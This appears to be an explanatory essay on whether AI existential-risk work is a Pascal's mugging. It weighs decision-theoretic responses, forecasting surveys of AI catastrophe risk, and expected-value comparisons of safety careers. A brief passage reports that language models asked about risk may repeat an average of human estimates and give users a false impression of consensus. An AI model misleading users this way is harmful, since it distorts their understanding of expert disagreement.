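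On this view, whether a donation to AI safety is a mugging depends on whether the donor takes the underlying account of the danger seriously, not on whether the donation is one of many. Kaczmarek imagines a home-made device that will destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if its rival is. A person torn between the two theories should not switch it on, however strange one of them would seem if the other turned out to be right. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the theories on which AI kills everyone is in much the same position.

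### Capping the value of outcomes

The mugger can always outbid Pascal's doubts because the value of what he offers has no upper limit. Suppose instead that saving n lives has a value of

n / (n + 10 billion).

Suppose the value of saving lives has an upper limit of 1, with one life worth about 10⁻¹⁰, 10 billion lives worth 0.5, and a trillion worth 0.99. If Pascal thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of keeping his promise, the offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶, or a millionth of a life, however many lives the mugger promises to save.

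On this formula, a 10% risk to all 8 billion people alive remains extremely important, since removing it is worth as much as saving about 465 million people for certain. But the far future adds little. Counting another 100 trillion future people raises the value of survival from 0.44 to almost 1, slightly more than doubling it, whereas ordinary multiplication would make survival more than 12,000 times as valuable.

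There is some independent support for capping utility. The standard justification for maximising expected utility is that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules must act as if they were maximising it. Kosonen notes that these rules imply a limit on utility. However, they don't determine where the limit lies, and if it were very high, the mugger's argument would work again.

A cap leads to the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Saving a trillion people for certain is worth 0.99, so it beats a 98% chance of saving any larger number, even 10⁵⁰. Kosonen finds this implausible as a view about ethics, and also shows that a cap on total welfare can favour gambles that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose 10 trillion people are in danger. Under one plan, there is a 98% chance that they all survive and a 2% chance that they all die. Under the other, each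 person has an independent 97% chance of surviving, so almost exactly 97% of them survive. The formula favours the second plan because it makes a very good result nearly certain, even though every person would be safer under the first.

It also matters whether the cap applies to what one person's choice achieves or to everything good in the universe. Suppose it applies to everything, and 10²⁰ people already live on distant planets. The total is then so close to the limit that saving one more life adds only 10⁻³⁰. Reaching the limit would add 10⁻¹⁰, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of reaching it is worth 10⁻²⁶, as much as saving 10,000 lives. Pascal would therefore still hand over his wallet, despite the cap.

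### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that a rational person must reject stochastically dominated options but may choose any of the others. This rule requires much less than maximizing expected value, and it neither caps value nor ignores any probability. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so it dominates the first.

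The principle behind this is hard to dispute, but on its own it permits almost any choice. It would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first is slightly more likely to save someone.

Tarsney's main result is that the rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total amount of good in the world. They don't know how much good there is apart from the effects of their own choice, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. They judge an option by how it changes the chance that the total passes each possible level. A small certain gain raises the total slightly in every case, whereas a gamble raises it a lot in a few cases. When the background is uncertain enough, the gamble can increase the chance of passing each level by more than the certain gain does.

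Here is an example. A person can save one life for certain or take a probability p of saving N lives. The value of everything else differs from its central estimate by 1,000 lives on average, in either direction, and larger deviations become exponentially less likely. Applying the definition, the gamble dominates if

p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/1,000)) / (1 − e^(−N/1,000)).

| Lives the gamble could save (N) | Probability needed to match the certain life in expected value | Probability needed to dominate it |
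|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.1% |

For moderate probabilities, the rule almost agrees with expected value. As the stakes grow, the probability at which it requires a person to take the gamble falls, but only to about 1 in 1,000. Below that, the person may still take the gamble but doesn't have to, however large the payoff. The rule would require people to prefer a 10% chance of saving billions of lives to saving one life for certain.

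The freedom this gives a donor depends on the amount of background uncertainty. If the typical deviation is 10 billion lives instead of 1,000, the probability needed to outweigh one certain life can fall to 1 in 10 billion. A deviation of more than about 25 billion lives would require a donor to prefer a 1 in 10 billion chance of preserving a vast future to the 2.5 lives saved by nets. Nobody knows how much good the universe contains, so the true deviation could easily be larger. Tarsney proves that enough background uncertainty makes any option with the higher expected value dominant, though more uncertainty is needed when that advantage comes from a smaller probability of a larger payoff. The result also requires that very large deviations not be too rare, and it largely disappears if deviations follow an ordinary bell curve.

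Tarsney's approach therefore explains why Pascal might be free to refuse, but it doesn't set a permanent boundary for Pascalian gambles. It also oddly implies that uncertainty about distant galaxies can affect which charity a person must choose. Tarsney acknowledges that this seems implausible at first, but defends it.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people who are unsure which view of risk to accept should act as fanaticism recommends. This follows if they should choose between theories by multiplying credence by stakes, but anyone who refuses to multiply probability by payoff when considering the mugger's offer can refuse to do so here too.

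*Against being fanatical* (Birnbaum, 2025) argues against fanaticism, and *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) examines the arguments for and against it in choices made for moral reasons. Rejecting one extreme doesn't establish the other, since Tarsney's argument against a general refusal to take long shots supports a weak form of fanaticism only with much more contentious premises.

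### Distrusting the estimate

Someone can accept expected value as a rule and still doubt a calculation that puts one charity a trillion times ahead of another. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take such estimates literally. He said they should treat an estimate as one piece of evidence, combine it with what they already know about how good projects usually are, and give it less weight the less reliable it is. This is called a Bayesian adjustment, after Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for updating beliefs on evidence.

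Suppose the merit of projects follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a project scoring 3 would be exceptional. If the errors in estimates of merit also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation s, then the score adjusted for error is the estimate divided by (1 + s²).

| Estimated merit | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted merit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
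| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

If errors grow in proportion to the estimate, a claim of a larger payoff gets a lower score. This would explain why a mugger can't make his offer more attractive by promising more.

Choosing the best-looking project makes the problem worse. Imagine 100 projects that would each save 10 lives, with estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 4 lives. The highest estimate will typically be about 20, so a donor who picks that project will typically save about half as many lives as they expected. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It arises even when nobody is biased, because the highest estimate is usually one that happened to be too high, and it is worse when the estimates are rougher.

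Karnofsky's critics replied that his starting assumptions imply absurdly low probabilities for some events. If merit follows the bell curve above, a project with a merit of 1,000 is practically impossible, and no realistic evidence could show otherwise. He answered that his assumptions were about how a project compares with the alternatives, and did not assign a tiny probability to any particular event. An estimate that one action has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives could be wrong because the chance is lower, or because it leaves out the far-reaching effects of the alternative. A child saved from malaria, for example, may go on to help many others. He added that evidence can sometimes raise a tiny probability a great deal. If someone picks a random whole number up to 10¹⁰⁰ and announces it, a listener can reasonably raise the probability that it was the number picked from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to more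 than 50% at once.

When Pascal adjusts for his own mistakes, the result depends mostly on his starting assumptions about how honest muggers are. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to make this adjustment. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, an offer that seems worth 1.5 wallets is really worth 0.75, so he should refuse it. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much to make the offer look equally good, and it is really worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal concludes that he should refuse the muggers who seem most honest and pay the ones who seem least honest.

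Russell then tries a more realistic model, in which the true probability centres on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three orders. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. He would then refuse an apparent hundredfold return, but not a thousandfold one.

The calculation seems to contain an error. On those assumptions, the median probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the average is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², slightly above Pascal's estimate, because the few cases in which the true probability is much higher dominate it. Expected value depends on the average, so Pascal would accept the hundredfold offer after all. This strengthens Russell's conclusion that allowing for mistakes changes how large an offer has to be but never protects Pascal from every offer. Karnofsky's adjustment can sharply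 reduce vast estimates if the merits of projects follow a bell curve, but not if they might differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

Karnofsky thought that the adjustment defeats only charities that rely on the size of the payoff and make no strong argument for their ability to have an impact. In his view, an existential risk charity that makes a strong overall case for its likely impact can still deserve support.

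An estimate of a 10% risk is less vulnerable to this kind of doubt, because even if it is ten times too high, the risk is still 1%. But larger probabilities can be unsupported too. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who defend a surprising hypothesis by giving it a probability such as 1% and then appealing to the stakes, without offering much new evidence. Someone who says a project would remove 1% of the risk from AI may be doing the same.

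### Chances of harm and an unknown future

The chance that the mugger would punish people who give in to threats might cancel out his promised reward, just as rival gods might cancel out Pascal's wager. Existential risk work could also do harm. Safety research might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, and publishing a list of dangerous viruses might help someone who wants to use one.

The cancellation works only if the two sides balance almost exactly. If a donation has a 3 in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in a trillion chance of causing one, the difference is 1 in a trillion, worth an expected 100 lives if 100 trillion are at stake. For a research project, there is usually some evidence to favour one side, though it may be weak, whereas for the mugger there is none. A donor who can't tell which way the evidence points has no reason to expect the work to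 help. This worry remains even if the baseline risk is 10%, because work on a large danger can still make it worse.

The value of the future might also be uncertain. Bostrom's calculation assumes that future lives will be good on average, but *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that nobody may be able to know this. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts, the accuracy of forecasts declined towards chance within five years, whereas the case for the far future assumes that lives will remain good for millions or billions of years. On this argument, someone with no evidence either way should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely, which makes the expected value of the long-term future zero.

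The remaining value is roughly the number of people the catastrophe would kill, multiplied by the reduction in risk. Gowers's estimate of eight million lives counts only people alive today, so the objection doesn't affect it or make a 10% risk any less urgent for them. But *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that when only this remaining value is counted, existential risk work does less good for the money than certain global health charities.

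Even slight evidence about whether the future will be good or bad changes this result. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the future contains the equivalent of 100 trillion good lives and a 49% chance of the equivalent of 100 trillion bad ones. The expected value is 2% of 100 trillion, or 2 trillion good lives, 250 times the number of people now alive. Defenders of work on the far future therefore need only a slight reason for optimism, such as the long-term rise in life expectancy or the gradual extension of moral concern to more groups. But it is hard to show that a trend of a few centuries is any evidence about the next million years.

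Tarsney (2023) models the related doubt that people's influence on the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead they look. In these models, the case for longtermism looks robust if people maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A donor who objects to relying on such probabilities can't use that result to answer the doubt about prediction.

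## How large the risk is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The argument that the risk is large depends on a forecast for this century, not for the next million years. Nobody can make that forecast by counting past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. Published estimates are mostly judgements, and those for AI range from almost zero to near certainty.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

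*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They were asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, well below the 5 billion in Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe.

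The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

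If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one happened. The median expert thinks a smaller disaster is likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

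Estimates of extinction itself are harder to compare. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5% in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. His two judgements are compatible if most of the danger comes from systems that companies have yet to build.

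*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates differ. One camp sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments persuades people, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn them.

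### Ord's estimates by cause

The most widely used estimates come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best guesses of the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he discussed how four of the risks had changed.

| Cause | 2020 estimate | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |
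| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Other known human-made risks, such as permanent dictatorship | 1 in 50 | Not discussed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Not discussed |
| Total | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

The estimate for natural causes has the best support. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping it out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. Our survival is weaker evidence about disasters that leave survivors who never recover, and no evidence about threats that people invented in the past hundred years.

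Near-misses provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for a war between the United States and Russia, or 2% to 39% over a century if the risk stayed constant. They think the risk of nuclear war this century is around 3%, and that it would be reckless to assume less than 1%. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is much lower than any of these because he knows of no scientific pathway by which a war with present arsenals would kill everyone. In 2024 he thought the risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, a new arms race looked likely, and the largest funder of work on nuclear peace had left the field.

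Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is close to one from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley report that the median participant there gave a 2% chance that such a pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 10% chance that one would kill at least a billion people. Covid-19 gave Ord reasons both to lower and to raise his estimate. Scientists developed several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He also worried that language models would help more people make dangerous pathogens.

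The 1 in 10 for AI is the product of a 50% chance that AI reaches human level by 2120 and a 20% chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe. Someone who is now almost sure that such AI will arrive by then, but keeps the 20%, should put the risk at nearly 1 in 5. In 2024 Ord saw both bad and good developments: large companies had begun to race each other, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. He also found language models somewhat reassuring, because they are not inherently agents and because they learned from human writing and so might stop improving near the human level. AI's recent successes in mathematics make the second reason look weaker.

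Ord warned that his numbers are not precise and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, which he put at 1 in 10, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought that even this implied too much precision. An estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high, but it can't be a hundred times too low. MichaelA also couldn't tell whether Ord's AI estimate covers only AI systems that seize control, or also people who use obedient systems to seize it.

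### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated risks to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. A quarter of the specialists gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. The organisers paid participants for persuading each other, but months of argument changed few minds. A later study by the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

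One way to choose between the groups is to compare how well they predict other things. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

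That doesn't show the specialists are right about extinction. Faster progress makes powerful AI likely to arrive sooner, but the groups also disagree about what it would do. Specialists did worse on some other questions, such as how quickly green hydrogen would become cheap. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

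### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One version of the main question on risk asked how likely future progress in AI was to result in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

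Other researchers received slightly different versions of the question at random. Limiting it to the next 100 years left the median at 5%. Limiting it to catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI raised the median to 10%. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Small changes in wording can evidently double the answer, but all three medians are far above one in a million.

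The 5% is also hard to use in a cost-benefit calculation based on deaths, because the survey question covers outcomes in which humans permanently lose power without dying. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some written answers suggest extinction is a small part.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

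People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give much higher estimates than researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard University (2026) that asked a slightly reworded version of the same question, and the audience's average answer before the event was about 50%. The wording and improvements in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but self-selection probably explains much of it.

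Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the whole profession, since people may become AI researchers partly because they expect AI to transform the world.

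About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to worry about AI, so the gap between the two groups' estimates may partly reflect who took part. But people who find the evidence for a danger convincing are also more likely to join a community that works on it.

The format of a question can affect a risk estimate more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then told them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to give their estimate as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal suggests that people anchor on the kinds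 of numbers each format brings to mind.

Another of titotal's reasons is misplaced humility. Someone who knows little about volcanoes may feel arrogant putting the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years below 5%, though scientists put it at about 1 in 14,000. AI Impacts doubts that such errors explain its own result, because a researcher who meant one in a million would probably have typed 0% or 1%, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

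Published estimates can also influence later ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what humans have written, and may give users a false impression of consensus.

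The optimiser's curse also tends to make the threat at the top of a ranking look worse than it is. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulates a researcher who assesses 100 threats and often misjudges them by a factor of 100 or more. In one run, the threat that looked worst had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of 60,000.

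The model relies on strong assumptions, as titotal stresses. It assumes that true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and that threats ten times as likely are ten times as rare. Under these assumptions, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. Anyone who thinks there is good specific evidence about AI would start from different assumptions. The simulation is still a good reason to be more suspicious of a high estimate for a poorly understood threat than of the same estimate for a well-studied one.

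### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction from AI.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no such reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

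A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory connects the abilities of an AI system to the chance that it kills everyone.

The remaining reason to trust the estimates is that some forecasters have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction. They also argue that it is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster overestimates tiny risks. If one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the usual scoring rules,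 it would take somewhere between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to show that the first is better. One popular rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, so cautious forecasters have a reason to guess high.

The statistical point is weaker against high estimates. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, it would take roughly 10,000 forecasts to detect a forecaster who never said less than 10%, or a million on the stricter count. For a claimed risk of 10%, the more serious problem is that there are no comparable events on which to test the forecaster.

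Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of estimates that no one can justify to the public. They would still let companies use them, and they think forecasts of AI's economic effects could help governments.

### How much precision a decision needs

AI Impacts replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a government that leaves a technology alone is also relying on a guess, usually unstated, about how dangerous it is. Grace does not consider the survey's forecasts reliable, but thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess.

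Shulman and Thornley instead reply that the estimates often only have to exceed some low value. If the tournament's figures for extinction from AI are spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, and the specialists' 3% is about 0.4%. Spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points, which is about 3% of the risk on the superforecasters' figure and 0.4% on the specialists'. A government could reasonably fund the work on either estimate. But if the risk were 1 in 30 million, as the college graduates said when asked for odds, removing all of it would not justify the cost.

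The disagreement matters more for expensive policies. A pause in AI development that delayed new medicines and cost trillions of dollars might be sensible at a risk of 10% and foolish at 0.1%. A researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision, then asking whether it is that high. This avoids arguing over whether the risk is 5% or 15% when both lead to the same choice.

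Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they recommend policies that would help at any plausible level of risk, including a negligible one. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what a probability of AI catastrophe assumes about precautions. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. A forecaster who says 1% may think AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but people will work hard enough to prevent a disaster. In the second case, the estimate would be a poor reason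 to cut spending on safety, because it assumes that work will be done.

### Who has to prove their case

Narayanan and Kapoor list many reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but say little about why they might underestimate it. They defend this imbalance by arguing that high estimates are being used to justify limits on freedom, so the people who want those limits must defend their estimates. They argue that a liberal government should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

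Price, writing with the *Challenger* disaster in mind, puts the heavier burden on people who dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind a government imposing on a company by stopping it from releasing a model, while Price has in mind a company imposing on everyone by exposing them to a danger they did not agree to. A company that builds such a system also acts on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough. Neither principle helps much in judging a vaccine programme or a research grant, which restrict nobody and have benefits even if the catastrophe never happens.

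People also disagree about how likely the risk is before they look at the evidence. Ben Garfinkel writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that some people who worry about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if the risk should start near 50% until evidence lowers it. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low estimate and need arguments to raise it. The evidence about AI is too ambiguous to change either group's estimate much, which may be why the estimates stay far apart.

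Garfinkel also suggests that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Many threats seem at first to have something like a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Models and historical data have let researchers rule out much of the danger from climate change, but nobody can yet do the same for AI. If the 10% is reasonable, there is about a 90% chance that a clearer understanding would make people less worried. Garfinkel thinks it can still be rational to concentrate on AI in the meantime, even though the effort will probably look misguided afterwards.

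## Whether the chance that one person makes a difference is too small

Even if the risk from AI is 10%, someone considering a career reducing it still needs to know how likely their work is to change the outcome, and forecasts of catastrophe don't provide that probability. People who say that a 10% risk can't be a Pascal's mugging often leave out this second probability.

### God's coin

In Thornley's story of God's coin, a stranger asks for a passerby's wallet and promises in return to fix the coin toss that will send everyone to heaven or to hell. The passerby puts the chance of this at 1 in a bajillion (a made-up, enormous number), but the stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. Handing over the wallet would therefore save five people in expectation, since the coin might have sent everyone to heaven anyway. The passerby says this sounds like a Pascal's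 mugging, but the stranger replies that it can't be one because the probability of hell is 50%.

Thornley thinks this reply would persuade nobody, because the 50% chance is no evidence that the stranger can fix the coin. As one reader of the post noted, the story would work just as well if God were replaced by an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

Another reader answered that people who mention the high risk are usually discussing what governments should do, not individuals. Thornley accepted that if the risk is high, it is fairly safe to assume that the world or the US government has a good chance of averting it, but thought the same assumption about an individual was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

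Thornley does not conclude that AI safety is a mugging. Thornley argues that the future of AI is still very unsettled and that the post's readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chances of making a difference are far better than 1 in a bajillion. That is true, but almost any chance is better than 1 in a bajillion. Millions of other people are just as few introductions away, and they can't all have much influence over the same few decisions. A reader who had dealt with policymakers made the more practical point that they are fairly easy to reach and that one conversation with them does more than almost anything else. Nobody has measured how much such a conversation lowers the risk.

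### Small shares of a large effort

Yudkowsky rejects Pascalian reasoning but thinks it can make sense to contribute a small amount to a large effort that might well succeed. A reader of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* asked him whether this applied to a $100 donation to MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded. He replied that when a large effort must either succeed or fail, each extra dollar unavoidably raises the probability of success by only a tiny amount.

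A reader of Thornley's post defended a similar view by changing the coin story. In the reader's version, there are a bajillion costly actions, each with a 1 in a bajillion chance of saving everyone, and taking all of them is certain to work. Someone who rejects each action because its chance is tiny will take none of them, so everyone's fate will depend on the coin. The reader added that 10,000 altruists deciding about AI safety should likewise care about what they can achieve together.

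If a million people gave the original stranger their wallets, the chance that he controls the coin would still be 1 in a bajillion, because either he has the power or he doesn't. Ten thousand researchers, however, can achieve more than one, since they can try different approaches and catch each other's mistakes. But if the field had misunderstood the danger completely, its researchers would all fail together, and hiring more of them would help no more than giving the stranger more wallets. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works only for someone who already thinks that the field as a whole has a real chance of success.

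### Everyday precautions

People do a lot of work that will probably never matter. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis estimates that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, so a pilot who skips the briefing on engine failure will almost always get away with it. Passengers still want the pilot to do the briefing. Lewis says much the same of building inspectors, since one careless inspection rarely brings a building down.

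Small risks also add up. Lewis roughly estimates that someone in Britain who crosses a road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of injury. A person who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of injury.

Repetition makes these precautions easier to accept. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so pilots' briefings together almost certainly save somebody. But an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If 10,000 people together lower its probability by one percentage point, there is still a 99% chance that all their work makes no difference. Lewis's example of asteroid detection is closer to existential risk work, because astronomers are also guarding against a single disaster that will probably never come. Few people think the astronomers are wasting their time.

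### How far voting is a good comparison

Voting is the standard comparison, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, yet few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, estimates that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 of swinging the result. He guesses that a talented person who spent a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance only ten to a hundred times smaller, with far more at stake. He sees no point between the two cases at which people should stop relying on expected value.

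A vote can be worth casting for the sake of other people even if it is worth almost nothing to the voter. Suppose the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of electing it. The vote is then worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter but $3,000 to the country.

The chance that one vote matters depends on how uncertain the result is. Suppose a million other people vote, and one candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. That range covers about 100,000 possible vote counts, one of which is an exact tie, so the chance that an extra vote breaks a tie is about 1 in 100,000. But if we knew that each voter independently had a 51% chance of choosing the leading candidate, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

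A single vote can decide an election even though the result is all-or-nothing. A single contribution can matter to existential risk in the same way, though some people object that it can't because humanity either survives or doesn't. If a certain amount of safety work would be just enough to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody knows how much, each extra worker has some chance of being the one who makes it enough. That chance is close to zero if AI will be safe anyway, or if no realistic amount of work could make it safe, as it is for a voter in a landslide. A 10% forecast of disaster isn't enough to estimate a worker's chance of making the difference, because it could mean that the outcome is still undecided or that there is a 10% chance that disaster is already unavoidable.

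The comparison with voting fails in other ways. Past elections and opinion polls give voters some idea of how close the result will be, and a ballot counts for the candidate the voter chose. Safety researchers have no such record, and can't be sure that their work reduces the risk rather than increasing it. Voting also takes about an hour while a career takes decades, so a person might reasonably accept a slim chance of success when voting but not when choosing a career. Campaigning is a better comparison in terms of time, since it can take months. Many people also vote out of civic duty, so their voting doesn't show that they would act on a one-in-a-million chance of deciding anything.

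### One career among ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them lowers the risk by one percentage point divided by 10,000, or one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, each person's work saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

The safety career should be compared with what else the same person could do, such as giving $20,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities for 40 years. At $5,000 per life, those donations would save about 160 lives. The safety career looks 50 times better, even if future generations count for nothing. It would still match the donations if its chance of making a difference were only 1 in 50 million.

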